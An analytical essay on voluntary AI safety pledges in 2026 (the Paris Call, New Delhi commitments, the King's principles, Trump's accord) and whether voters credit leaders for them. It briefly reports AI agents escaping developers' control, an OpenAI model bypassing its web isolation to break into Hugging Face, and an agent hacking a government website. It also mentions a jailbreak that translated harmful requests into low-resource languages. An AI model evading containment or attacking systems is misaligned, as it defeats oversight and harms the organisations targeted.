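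### What became of the safety items from Seoul

Governments were due to propose shared thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit, but they published none there.

The hosts' main text was the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which opens by mentioning participants from more than 100 countries. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not ask which companies had published a framework on time. Diplomats use "note" when they don't want to promise anything about a subject.

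The environmental coalition came closest to a new company pledge. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported it alongside an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. Both suited France, which sells low-carbon electricity.

The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation, although the hosts had already softened the safety agenda. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

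Critics wanted much more. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the AI risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, told Deccan Herald that ambiguous pledges were "a step backwards". The same article argued that the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results. But a summit can't impose such requirements, because its declaration binds no company. A leader who wanted them would have had to ask a parliament at home to pass them.

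The European Union had already done so. Its rules for general-purpose models were to take effect in August 2025, six months after the summit. If pledges are a stopgap until laws take effect, a European host had less need of them than a British or American one. France had also set up a national institute for evaluating AI ten days before the summit, although it brought existing public bodies together and had no legal status of its own. Macron may therefore have dropped the pledges because the law had made them unnecessary, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with what he did in 2026.

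### What the companies promised in November 2026

On 9 November Macron obtained the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, even though the EU rules were already in force and, since August, the Commission had been able to fine developers for breaking them. The table shows what the Call commits developers to on four subjects, based on the version on Government.nl.

| Subject | What developers undertake | Limits in the wording |
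|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | They "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date, and no rule on how much detail |
| Independent evaluation | They will "support" evaluation by qualified outsiders | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown | They will build fail-safe mechanisms to restrict, pause or stop models | Only for operations "within their control", and no event that would oblige a company to use them |
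| Incident reporting | With the other signatories, they "recognize the value" of stronger reporting | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The promise on outside evaluation uses "appropriate" twice, but its reference to existing practices weakens it more. A company that already gives an outside group two weeks with each new model can carry on as before, and one that gives outsiders no access could argue that this is its existing practice.

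The shutdown promise is the most substantial. It covers training and a company's internal use of a model, while the earlier pledges had concentrated on release. This was sensible to ask for in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had got out of companies' control before those companies had released anything. The promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, which is also reasonable because Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights of some of their models and cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

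But a company can keep this promise by having an off switch, even if it never uses it. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to name a level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

The wording is weakest on incidents. The signatories say they are "committed" to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but they do not specify what counts as an incident, who should be told or how soon. A company could keep quiet about a serious incident for six months, against the spirit of the Call, without clearly breaking any specific commitment in it.

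The EU's AI Act is already stricter than the Call for companies that sell their most powerful models in Europe. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore promised the French president less on reporting than EU law already required of them. The Call is more useful in Canada or Bahrain, which have no such law, and perhaps for models that a company uses internally and never sells.

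News reports made the promises sound firmer than they were. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that the firms had committed to "shutting down their systems when things go awry", but they had committed only to having the means to do so. Scott also noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Call lacked enforcement, and also noted the absence of shared limits on risk. The complaint about enforcement is slightly unfair, since a pledge with penalties would be a contract or a law. The missing limits are a better objection, because the signatories could have agreed on some without legislation. CeSIA had helped organise an international appeal for "red lines" on AI in September 2025. Governments had given themselves until February 2025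 to propose shared thresholds, so they were 21 months late by the time of the Call.

The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, though they set no date. If they follow through, this would let outsiders compare two companies' test results directly. Including this improvement suggests that the host wanted more than an announcement, since few voters care about standard formats.

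### Commitments "from all"

On the evening of the meeting, Macron wrote on X that he had brought together about fifty people, including heads of state and government and the leaders of "the largest AI laboratories". He added that "we obtained commitments from all of them" ("Nous avons obtenu des engagements de tous") on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility.

The signatures do not support this. The United States took part without signing, and China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The Prime Minister of Canada published the first list of signatories, which has 20 names: six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

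Most people who read Macron's post would have taken "all" to mean that everyone present had promised something specific. His defenders could read it as every kind of participant, since governments, companies and researchers each appear on the list. Or perhaps everyone on the call agreed in conversation that something ought to be done. Still, Macron overstated how many people had agreed, whereas the White House in 2023 had overstated how many AI systems its pledges covered. He ended by writing of security "garantie par l'engagement de chacun" (guaranteed by each person's commitment), a strong claim to make about a text with so many qualifications.

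The Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories conflict, mostly because the Canadian statement was still "open to new endorsements" and "being updated". Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom probably joined overnight, so the later Dutch list is the better guide to the countries. The safe count for companies is nine, the number that appear on both lists. A tenth, Sakana AI, is on the Canadian list but missing from the Dutch one, which adds its home country, Japan. It is unclear whether the two changes are connected.

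Google's absence is harder to interpret than Meta's. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, so its absence was consistent. Google had signed that code, and it had signed Trump's accord in September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories of the American text, and only Anthropic and OpenAI went on to sign the French one. Nvidia and xAI also did not sign it. A company that sells to the American government might hesitate to sign a text which that government had declined to sign, although Microsoft sells plenty to it and still signed.

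Oddly, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, does not mention Britain's own signature. It reports that Andy Burnham thanked Macron, mentioned cancer and dementia treatment, and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, the successor to Sunak's testing body. It also reports that AI would top the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027.

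France had acted similarly seven weeks before. On 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not among the signatories. Macron and his co-signatories then listed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in the Paris Call among the efforts that had laid its groundwork. French officials may have objected to the September wording, and Macron may also have preferred a text named after Paris.

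### What had changed since February 2025

The danger had become much easier to see since February 2025, when speakers who warned about it had to talk about the future. Macron wrote in November 2026 that AI was advancing very fast and that people had "already seen" the real risks to collective security. Scott described AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, whose founders are French, and both companies signed the Paris Call.

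Macron's shift towards regulation came fairly late. In November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit, he was still asking for lighter European rules, telling an event in the Grand Palais that "simplification is key for all of us", as Science|Business reported. By June 2026 he was using the G7 summit in Evian to urge wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU Radio (2026). Sam Altman made a similar plea there, telling G7 leaders and more than a dozen AI executives at a lunch that the future of AI should not be shaped "just by the companies building the most capable systems", as SecurityWeek reported.

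On 14 October 2026 Macron devoted a whole defence council to AI, and the Paris Call followed 26 days later. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) contrasted the council with the state of French law. Companies' security obligations were waiting for a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. This lends some support to the stopgap explanation, since a president who could not get even an overdue bill to the floor might have turned to promises instead. But the bill concerns ordinary cybersecurity, and French officials did not present the Call as a step towards passing it.

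The stopgap explanation is harder to reconcile with the order of events. If pledges were stopgaps, officials would seek them before a law arrived and lose interest once it was in force. Macron did the reverse, obtaining no safety pledge when the European rules were six months away and obtaining one when they had applied for fifteen months. A sincere official could answer that the law had proved insufficient, since most governments have nothing like it and the incidents of 2026 involved models inside companies. That is plausible, but it would mean Macron was using the pledge to extend an existing law rather than to fill the time until one arrived.

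Votes explain little of this. When Macron announced the €109 billion, the French constitution's limit of two consecutive terms already barred him from standing in the April 2027 election. He might have wanted to help his political allies, or he might have cared about his reputation abroad or what historians would write.

Macron chose the subject of each announcement to suit whoever was coming. The Call came on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference he had helped to launch in 2018. A day later, the Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) set out commitments on AI and children. The Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026) followed on 2 December, during a summit for technology entrepreneurs. With these three texts in 24 days, Macron had added safety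 to his list without giving up on industry.

Danger seems to best explain why he took up frontier safety, but his position as a host better explains why he wanted a separate French text, ready for the first day of a French conference, instead of signing the September one.

### Languages and jobs in New Delhi

India had co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in February 2026. On 19 February the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary pledges by foreign and Indian developers, which his government called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies would share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their models, so officials could study the effects on jobs and skills. They would also improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings, particularly those of poorer countries.

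Both subjects concern Indian ministers. More than five million people work in the country's technology and outsourcing industry, which sells many of the services that AI now performs. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a model that works only in English is of little use to most of the population. The Indian participants included Sarvam AI and BharatGen, which build models for Indian languages and would benefit if customers began comparing models by how well they handle those languages.

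Neither commitment requires a company to withhold a dangerous model or to say when it would. The New Delhi text differs so much from the Seoul text that a reader might not guess they came from the same series of summits.

The commitments also required little new work from the largest companies. Anthropic had been publishing data since February 2025 on how people use its Claude models. OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September and a set of test questions in Indian languages in November. The Indian government was largely announcing work the leading developers already had under way, though the commitments could still have extended these practices to companies that did neither.

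As in Paris, much of the attention went to investment. Vaishnaw put the promises for infrastructure at more than $250 billion. Two Indian conglomerates had announced large plans: Reliance's was worth $110 billion over seven years, and Adani's $100 billion over roughly ten. If the minister's total included both in full, they made up 84% of it. The memorable photograph showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi on stage with a row of executives raising their joined hands, except that Altman and Dario Amodei, who were standing next to each other, would not hold each other's hands.

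Language testing is also relevant to safety. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu, in which its safeguards worked badly. Companies that test their models properly in Tamil or Marathi may find similar weaknesses. An Indian official could sincerely have thought such testing more urgent than a threshold for biological weapons.

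The stopgap explanation is weaker for New Delhi. Three months before the summit, the Indian government had published guidelines in which it saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. An election is not an obvious motive either, as the next national one was about three years away. The New Delhi case supports the narrower claim that the host decides which problem the companies promise to help with.

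### A host whom nobody elects

King Charles doesn't run for election, so his involvement suggests that politicians' wish for re-election isn't the only reason for voluntary AI promises. He met AI leaders at Dumfries House on 17 September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles 78 days later, on 4 December. By coincidence, the Biden White House had also taken 78 days to produce its first pledges.

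The principles are broad. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Under the principles, humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and power over the technology should be accountable. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, serve people and the environment, create more fulfilling work and widen access to education. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.

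As host, the King influenced the subject much as Macron and Vaishnaw did, even though he seeks no votes. He has campaigned on the environment for more than fifty years, and this interest showed when he said at Buckingham Palace that he wanted to ensure "that humanity, as part of nature, remains sacred".

Some reports presented the principles as more like a government's achievement. LaCasse's article had a headline saying that the "UK secures" pledges from developers, and it described developers as promising that they "will" build models that are safe, honest and transparent by design. Ditchley's announcement supports neither claim. It credits the King with convening the meeting and Ditchley with running the confidential talks that followed. It mentions government only as one of several sectors, including universities and charities, whose "leading voices" were at the reception. It calls the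 companies' people "participants" and describes the text as a set of human values and limits "against which we might judge our choices".

The confusion is understandable, because the King is head of state and Burnham came to the party. LaCasse also wrote that it was unclear whether the principles bound anyone. Ditchley had partly answered this by saying that they were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. If companies did sign the principles, as LaCasse reported, they may count as a loose company pledge. But Ditchley's announcement doesn't mention any signing or quote any company making a promise, so it is safer to call the principles values that companies helped to write.

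The test therefore shows only that somebody who needs no votes can want voluntary AI principles and get them, so electoral credit cannot be the whole explanation for such texts. Electoral credit may still matter to presidents, because a president and a king may do similar things for different reasons.

The King also could not have proposed a law instead. A president who announces a pledge could have sent a bill to the legislature, so observers can learn something about him from his choice of the pledge. The King's case therefore bears on why hosts seek promises from companies, but hardly on why officials prefer promises to laws.

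Credit in a looser sense still mattered at Buckingham Palace. A monarchy needs the public to think it is worth having, and a king who brings rivals together on a worrying subject looks useful. Ditchley is a charity that relies on donors, and its director spoke of an "extraordinary gathering". George Osborne of OpenAI thanked the King for helping "to secure the brighter, safer future we all want to see". Mayhew's account of politicians could cover most of this if voters became the public and re-election became survival, but it would then explain almost any public event.

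The elected government may also have benefited, because Burnham could attend a palace reception about responsible AI without having drafted the principles or having to defend them. Two days before the reception, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek common safeguards through the G20 before introducing an AI law of their own. Burnham had warned that week of a "dangerous tipping point". Nothing in Ditchley's account suggests that his officials arranged the reception.

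Companies may promise more when they fear regulation more, which would help explain how little the King obtained. Biden's staff could at least point to bills in Congress, and they obtained eight commitments. The hosts at Seoul obtained a deadline and a promise to hold back dangerous models. The King had no rules to threaten companies with, and he obtained a set of broad principles that may not bind them at all. The Paris Call doesn't fit this pattern well, because companies promised rather little to a host backed by a European statute. Since that law was already in force, they may have felt that they had no regulation left to prevent.

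The companies' reasons for taking part may explain the announcements better than any host's reasons do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the audience at the palace that he valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation" to deeper questions about values, The Straits Times reported. An executive gives up very little by discussing such questions with a king. Within ten weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI signed or helped write the American, French and royal texts, although the three hosts wanted quite different things.

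## Whether voters give leaders credit for company pledges

It is hard to find out whether company pledges win votes for presidents and prime ministers. No published experiment seems to have tested this for AI pledges. The closest evidence comes from American research on local grants and spending on natural disasters.

### Evidence from grants and disasters

In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (2012), the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood studied how members of Congress get credit for federal money. They collected nearly 170,000 press releases that House members issued between 2005 and 2010, and measured how often each member claimed credit for spending. They also ran experiments that varied how many messages people read from a legislator and how much money the legislator claimed credit for. People responded more to the number of messages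 than to the sums. A legislator who announces five small grants should therefore get more credit than one who announces a single large one.

If voters respond to pledges as they do to grants, barely distinguishing small from large, they are unlikely to notice whether companies promised to hold back dangerous models or only to test them. A weak pledge will then earn a leader about as much credit as a strong one. That gives the leader no electoral reason to spend weeks negotiating a stronger pledge, but it does give him a reason to hold several events instead of one. Macron's three texts in 24 days would fit that pattern.

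But most people know little about their member of Congress, so a few messages about a new fire engine can change their opinion of that member, whereas nearly everyone already has an opinion of the president. A grant is also real money, and hardly anyone objects to a fire engine, while voters may doubt that a company will keep its promise or may dislike the company.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) is more discouraging for a politician who wants credit for safety. They compared each American county's votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief after a disaster, but made no detectable gain where it had paid for preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage, which made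 it much better value than relief.

An AI safety pledge is a form of preparation. If Healy and Malhotra's result carries over to AI, a leader should expect no votes for a pledge and would win more by waiting for an accident and then helping the victims generously. But the analogy has several weak points. Relief often reaches voters as money, and no agency sends cheques to people whose records an AI agent has stolen. Healy and Malhotra could also compare counties that received money with counties that didn't, which isn't possible for Trump's accord because every American got the same one. And they measured spending, not publicity, so their data can't be used to judge whether a signing ceremony succeeds in making prevention visible.

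Together, the two studies suggest that voters might reward the announcement of a pledge while ignoring its terms and any accidents it prevents. Trump's accord of 29 September 2026 is the best case for testing this, because pollsters asked about his handling of AI before and after the signing, and an election followed five weeks later.

### The two months before the signing

The accord was partly a response to security failures that had already happened. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that the model responsible had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that, a week before the signing, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents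 had hacked into an Australian government website during testing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored concerns some of its staff raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach.

Several developers were by then calling for a slower pace, and Duball considered Dario Amodei of Anthropic the loudest of them. Industries rarely ask for this in public, and the calls made the danger harder for a president to dismiss.

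In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans feared that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen from 36% to 39% in a month, and only 11% thought the effect was positive. In a September AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

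The White House had been talking to the companies since at least 4 August, when it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Eight weeks after the meeting, five of the same companies and xAI signed a public text with much more ceremony.

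Trump had meanwhile written on Truth Social, his social network, that AI needed only a "strong and smart" president as a guardrail, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. This is an unusually clear example of credit-claiming, because it presents the president himself as the safety measure. But the danger and the political pressure grew in the same weeks, so the timing alone can't show which of them influenced him.

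### What the six companies signed

Duball calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Deutscher calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now wants officials to use for AI. Trump posted the document on Truth Social late that Tuesday. Amodei, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed as chief executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Sam Altman.

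The accord has four points, which Deutscher summarises.

1. Companies should have "robust internal controls". These should track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends), and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team should run those controls.
3. An outside auditor should verify that the controls work.
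4. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes what the auditor finds.

Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, made much of this compulsory for publicly traded companies. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and investors can read the audited results. The accord uses the same structure without the penalties, and an AI auditor's report goes to the board.

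Deutscher notes that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. OpenAI's board, for example, formed a safety committee in 2024. The leading developers also had controls to stop models from launching attacks, though the Hugging Face breach had shown that these could fail. An auditor who tested such controls properly might find the next weakness before a model did, so the third point could matter even to a company that already does the rest.

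The accord improves on the 2023 pledges, in which companies promised to test whether their models could help people hack. In 2026 they also promised to stop the models from hacking by themselves, which suggests that somebody had learned from the incidents, as the stopgap explanation predicts. But the accord is weaker than the Seoul pledges because none of its four points sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. At Seoul companies had accepted that duty, although they chose the level themselves.

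The companies' representatives are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. The committee would count in the accord's favour if it had staff and access to the models, but as of 29 September Trump was only considering it.

### "Morally binding"

Trump's phrase for the accord is more accurate than critics might admit. With it, he concedes that the accord has no legal force, but people are likely to remember the word "binding". His comparison with a constitution is wrong, because courts can strike down government actions that breach a constitution but not those that breach the accord.

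He also gave a reason for leaving the companies to police themselves. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, adding that they were very complex. But it is unclear what the accord's outside auditors will do if outsiders can't understand the models, and if they can, a government could employ some of them.

He pointed to the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA for enforcement, saying of harmful uses that "we are going to nab them". Those agencies might catch a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank, but they would have no obvious reason to investigate a company whose audit was six months late.

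### The case for the accord and the case against it

Zuckerberg defended the commitment, telling reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies did not see it as the only thing they would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called the framework in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

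The accord was also available immediately, unlike a law. Speaker Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". Someone who believes him could reasonably prefer a company pledge covering current models to a law written for older ones. However, Johnson leads one of the two chambers that would have to reach that consensus, and Trump opposes federal legislation anyway. The risk of rules becoming outdated is also a better argument for a regulator who can update them than for having no regulator.

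Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that the risks would fall only with "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. His point about the race is the most serious, because a company that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a promise without a penalty doesn't change that incentive.

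For a joint promise to slow the race, each company has to be able to see whether the others are keeping it. A defender could reply that it helps for each company to know that its rivals have accepted the same duties, and Huang said that the developers were "moving together as one". But if each auditor reports only to the board that hired it, Google cannot know what happened at xAI. Publishing even a short version of each report would improve the accord a good deal and would need no law.

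### Polls before and after

Trump's ratings on AI were poor before the signing. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 30% of voters approved of his handling of it, 47% disapproved and 22% were unsure. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published two weeks before the accord, found that 23% of 1,000 respondents thought he had handled AI well and 57% thought he had handled it poorly, seven points more than in March.

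Public ratings of Trump's handling of AI were still poor afterwards. In the first days of October, 33% approved and 52% disapproved, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A week later, 67% disapproved in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026). In November, 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to EconoTimes, which cited The Independent.

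| Date | Poll | Who answered | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Puck | Voters | 30% | 47% |
| Published 14 September | UMass Poll | Americans | 23% ("well") | 57% ("poorly") |
| 1–5 October | Navigator Research | Americans | 33% | 52% |
| 9–13 October | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in International Business Times | Adults | – | 67% |
| November | Reuters/Ipsos, in EconoTimes | Registered voters | 26% | 56% |

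These polls can support opposite conclusions about the accord, depending on which ones are compared. Approval rises by ten points from the UMass poll to Navigator's, which could be read as a sign that the accord succeeded. But disapproval also rises by ten points from the UMass poll to the ABC one, which could be read as a sign that it failed. Disapproval falls by eleven points between the last two polls in the table, although Ipsos worked on both. It is very unlikely that public opinion actually moved like this in two months.

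Much of the variation probably comes from how the polls were conducted. Some pollsters interviewed registered voters and others interviewed all adults, who include many people with little interest in politics. The wording also varied, and saying a president has handled something "poorly" is not quite the same as disapproving. Polls also differ in how easily people can say they don't know, which matters a lot on a subject like AI. In Puck's poll, 22% were unsure, and in the November figures, 18% neither approved nor disapproved. If a pollster nudges those people to choose, approval and disapproval can both rise without anyone changing their mind.

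Two polls of 1,000 randomly chosen people can also differ by four points through chance alone, even if true approval stays at 30%. Other events also happened between the polls, including a war with Iran and an election campaign.

The October Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to showing how voters felt immediately after the signing. Its interviews ran from 30 September to 5 October, according to Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026). 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese article on the poll, reports that 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Most voters also wanted the government to write new regulations, according to a Reuters summary quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

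The ceremony did not reassure most voters, though it may have reassured some. Without an earlier answer to the same question, nobody can tell whether the 57% figure was lower or higher the week before.

Voters' ratings of Trump on AI may largely reflect their overall opinion of him. In a post-election survey on 6–9 November, Ipsos (2026) found that 36% of registered voters approved of his overall performance and 63% disapproved, a gap of 27 points. On AI the gap was 30 points. If people answer a question about AI based on their general view of the president, an accord would affect the AI ratings only by changing that view, which very few events do.

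Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked the same question about AI before and after the signing. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. In early October, it was 46% and 45%. Among Republicans, the favourable share rose from 47% to 54% and the unfavourable share fell from 48% to 39%. Republicans may have warmed to AI because Trump had just praised the companies that make it, or September may have been unusual, since their views were similar in December 2025 (55% favourable, 38% unfavourable). The question also measured whether people like AI, not whether they give Trump credit for making it safer.

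### What a proper test would be

Most people may never have heard of the accord, in which case they can't give leaders credit for it. Navigator reported that 59% had heard little or nothing about the events of 29 September, but it is unclear from the wording whether this refers to the summit or to the order renaming AI.

This also makes any effect very hard to detect in ordinary polls. Suppose 41% of people heard about the accord, and hearing about it raised their chance of approving of Trump's record on AI by five percentage points. Approval in the whole population would then rise by 5 × 0.41, or about two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 28%, a pollster would need to interview about 7,700 people before the signing and another 7,700 after it. The polls above with published sample sizes had between 1,000 and 1,705 respondents.

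An experiment would need far fewer people, because the researcher can make sure that they have heard the news. It could divide respondents at random into four groups:

- People in a comparison group read nothing about AI policy.
- Another group reads a short, neutral report of the accord.
- Another reads the same report with one more sentence, saying that a company faces no penalty for breaking its promise.
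- The last group reads that Congress has passed, and the president has signed, a law with the same four requirements.

Everyone then rates the president's handling of AI. If people who read the plain report rate him more highly than the comparison group does, he gets credit for the pledge. If the extra sentence removes the gain, that credit depends on voters not knowing the terms. The imaginary law would show whether legislation earns him more credit than a pledge, which is the most useful comparison for an official choosing between them. About 1,300 people in each group would be enough to detect a five-point difference.

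Researchers should also ask every group whether the country still needs an AI law. Edelman's argument about symbols is more about this answer than about the president's rating, since a pledge can calm people without making them grateful. Researchers should interview everyone again a month later, because a gain that fades in a week does little for a politician unless the election is only days away.

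The experiment would still exaggerate the effect, because its participants would be paid to read the news, whereas real voters hear a few seconds of it between items on petrol prices and Iran. It would measure how much credit a pledge can earn when people notice it. Adjusting that result for the share of people who do notice would give a rough idea of how much credit the pledge earns in practice.

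If a survey happened to be under way when the news broke, researchers can compare people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI companies ended nine days too early for this, and the October one began a day too late. Ipsos did survey Americans from 25 September to 1 October, but that survey measured consumer confidence.

### The midterm elections

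Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, but the result does not show what voters thought of the accord. In late August, 47% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the cost of living would be the most important factor in their vote, and after the election only 23% approved of Trump's handling of it. Walker (2026) reports in *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump* that Americans wanted the Democrats to focus on ending the war with Iran and lowering costs. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI, said in October that AI was not most Americans' main concern and should not be.

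The defeat also does not show that the accord won no votes, since Trump's party might have done slightly worse without it. The campaign had so many larger issues that the result is almost useless for measuring the accord's effect.

Leaders could still gain some credit on AI, though. In Navigator's October survey, 32% trusted Democrats more on AI, 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither party or were unsure. Only 20% trusted neither or were unsure on immigration. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center concluded from its own survey that there were "real potential rewards to either party" that could convince the public it had the right approach. Politicians who see these results may well try pledge ceremonies, even without evidence that ceremonies win credit.

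The accord falls some way short of what the public wants. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in July, 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. The accord partly meets the demand for independent review and does nothing about blocking. Respondents were also more likely to say that industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies (43%) than mainly to protect the public (9%). People who think such rules mainly benefit the companies may not give a president credit for a text that the companies were happy to sign. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released the day after the signing, found similar support for outside checks,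 with 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.

### Whether voters were the intended audience

If Trump wanted to reassure the general public, the signatories were an odd choice. Navigator found that the two best-known, Musk and Zuckerberg, were viewed unfavourably by 56% and 53% of Americans, and that 83% were unfamiliar with Amodei. But Republicans liked Musk by a margin of 31 points, so the pictures may have helped Trump more with his own supporters than with anyone else.

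Trump's phrase "morally binding" appeared in headlines around the world. Many editors put it in quotation marks, which journalists use to repeat a claim without vouching for it, so he got coverage but not much endorsement.

Investors had more reason than voters to read the four points. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Investors expect a well-run company to have internal controls, auditors and board committees, and business customers care about these too. Deutscher reported that more than 250 executives from Fortune 500 companies had helped the start-up AIUC write a standard for AI safety audits the year before. Hardly any voter has an opinion about board committees, so a text written mainly to win votes would probably have been different and might have included promises to protect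 children or jobs.

The companies may have been the most important audience. They gained the president's public confidence and took on no new legal duties. They also knew that his party might lose Congress within weeks. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported three days after the signing that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. If lawmakers proposed stricter bills, the companies could point to the accord as proof that they were already acting, whether or not voters remembered it.

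## What companies did after the announcements

In July 2024, a year after seven companies made their commitments at the White House, Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for MIT Technology Review, asked each company what it had done since, and six replied. She found that the companies had made more progress on watermarks and on attacking their own models to find flaws than on sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report problems. Nobody had done a comprehensive evaluation by then, according to Wang and colleagues, and the Biden administration had set up no way to monitor the companies.

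### Why hosts seldom check

Leaders get whatever credit a pledge brings on the day they announce it. Checking whether companies kept the pledge happens months later, costs money and interests few people. It is also risky for leaders, because an inspector may report that the companies changed nothing, which would make the leaders' achievement look empty. A report that every company complied would get hardly any newspaper coverage.

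Before any accident, a leader who exposes a company for breaking its safety pledge mostly reminds people of a danger he said he had dealt with. He might still want proof of the broken pledge so that he could blame the company if an accident happened.

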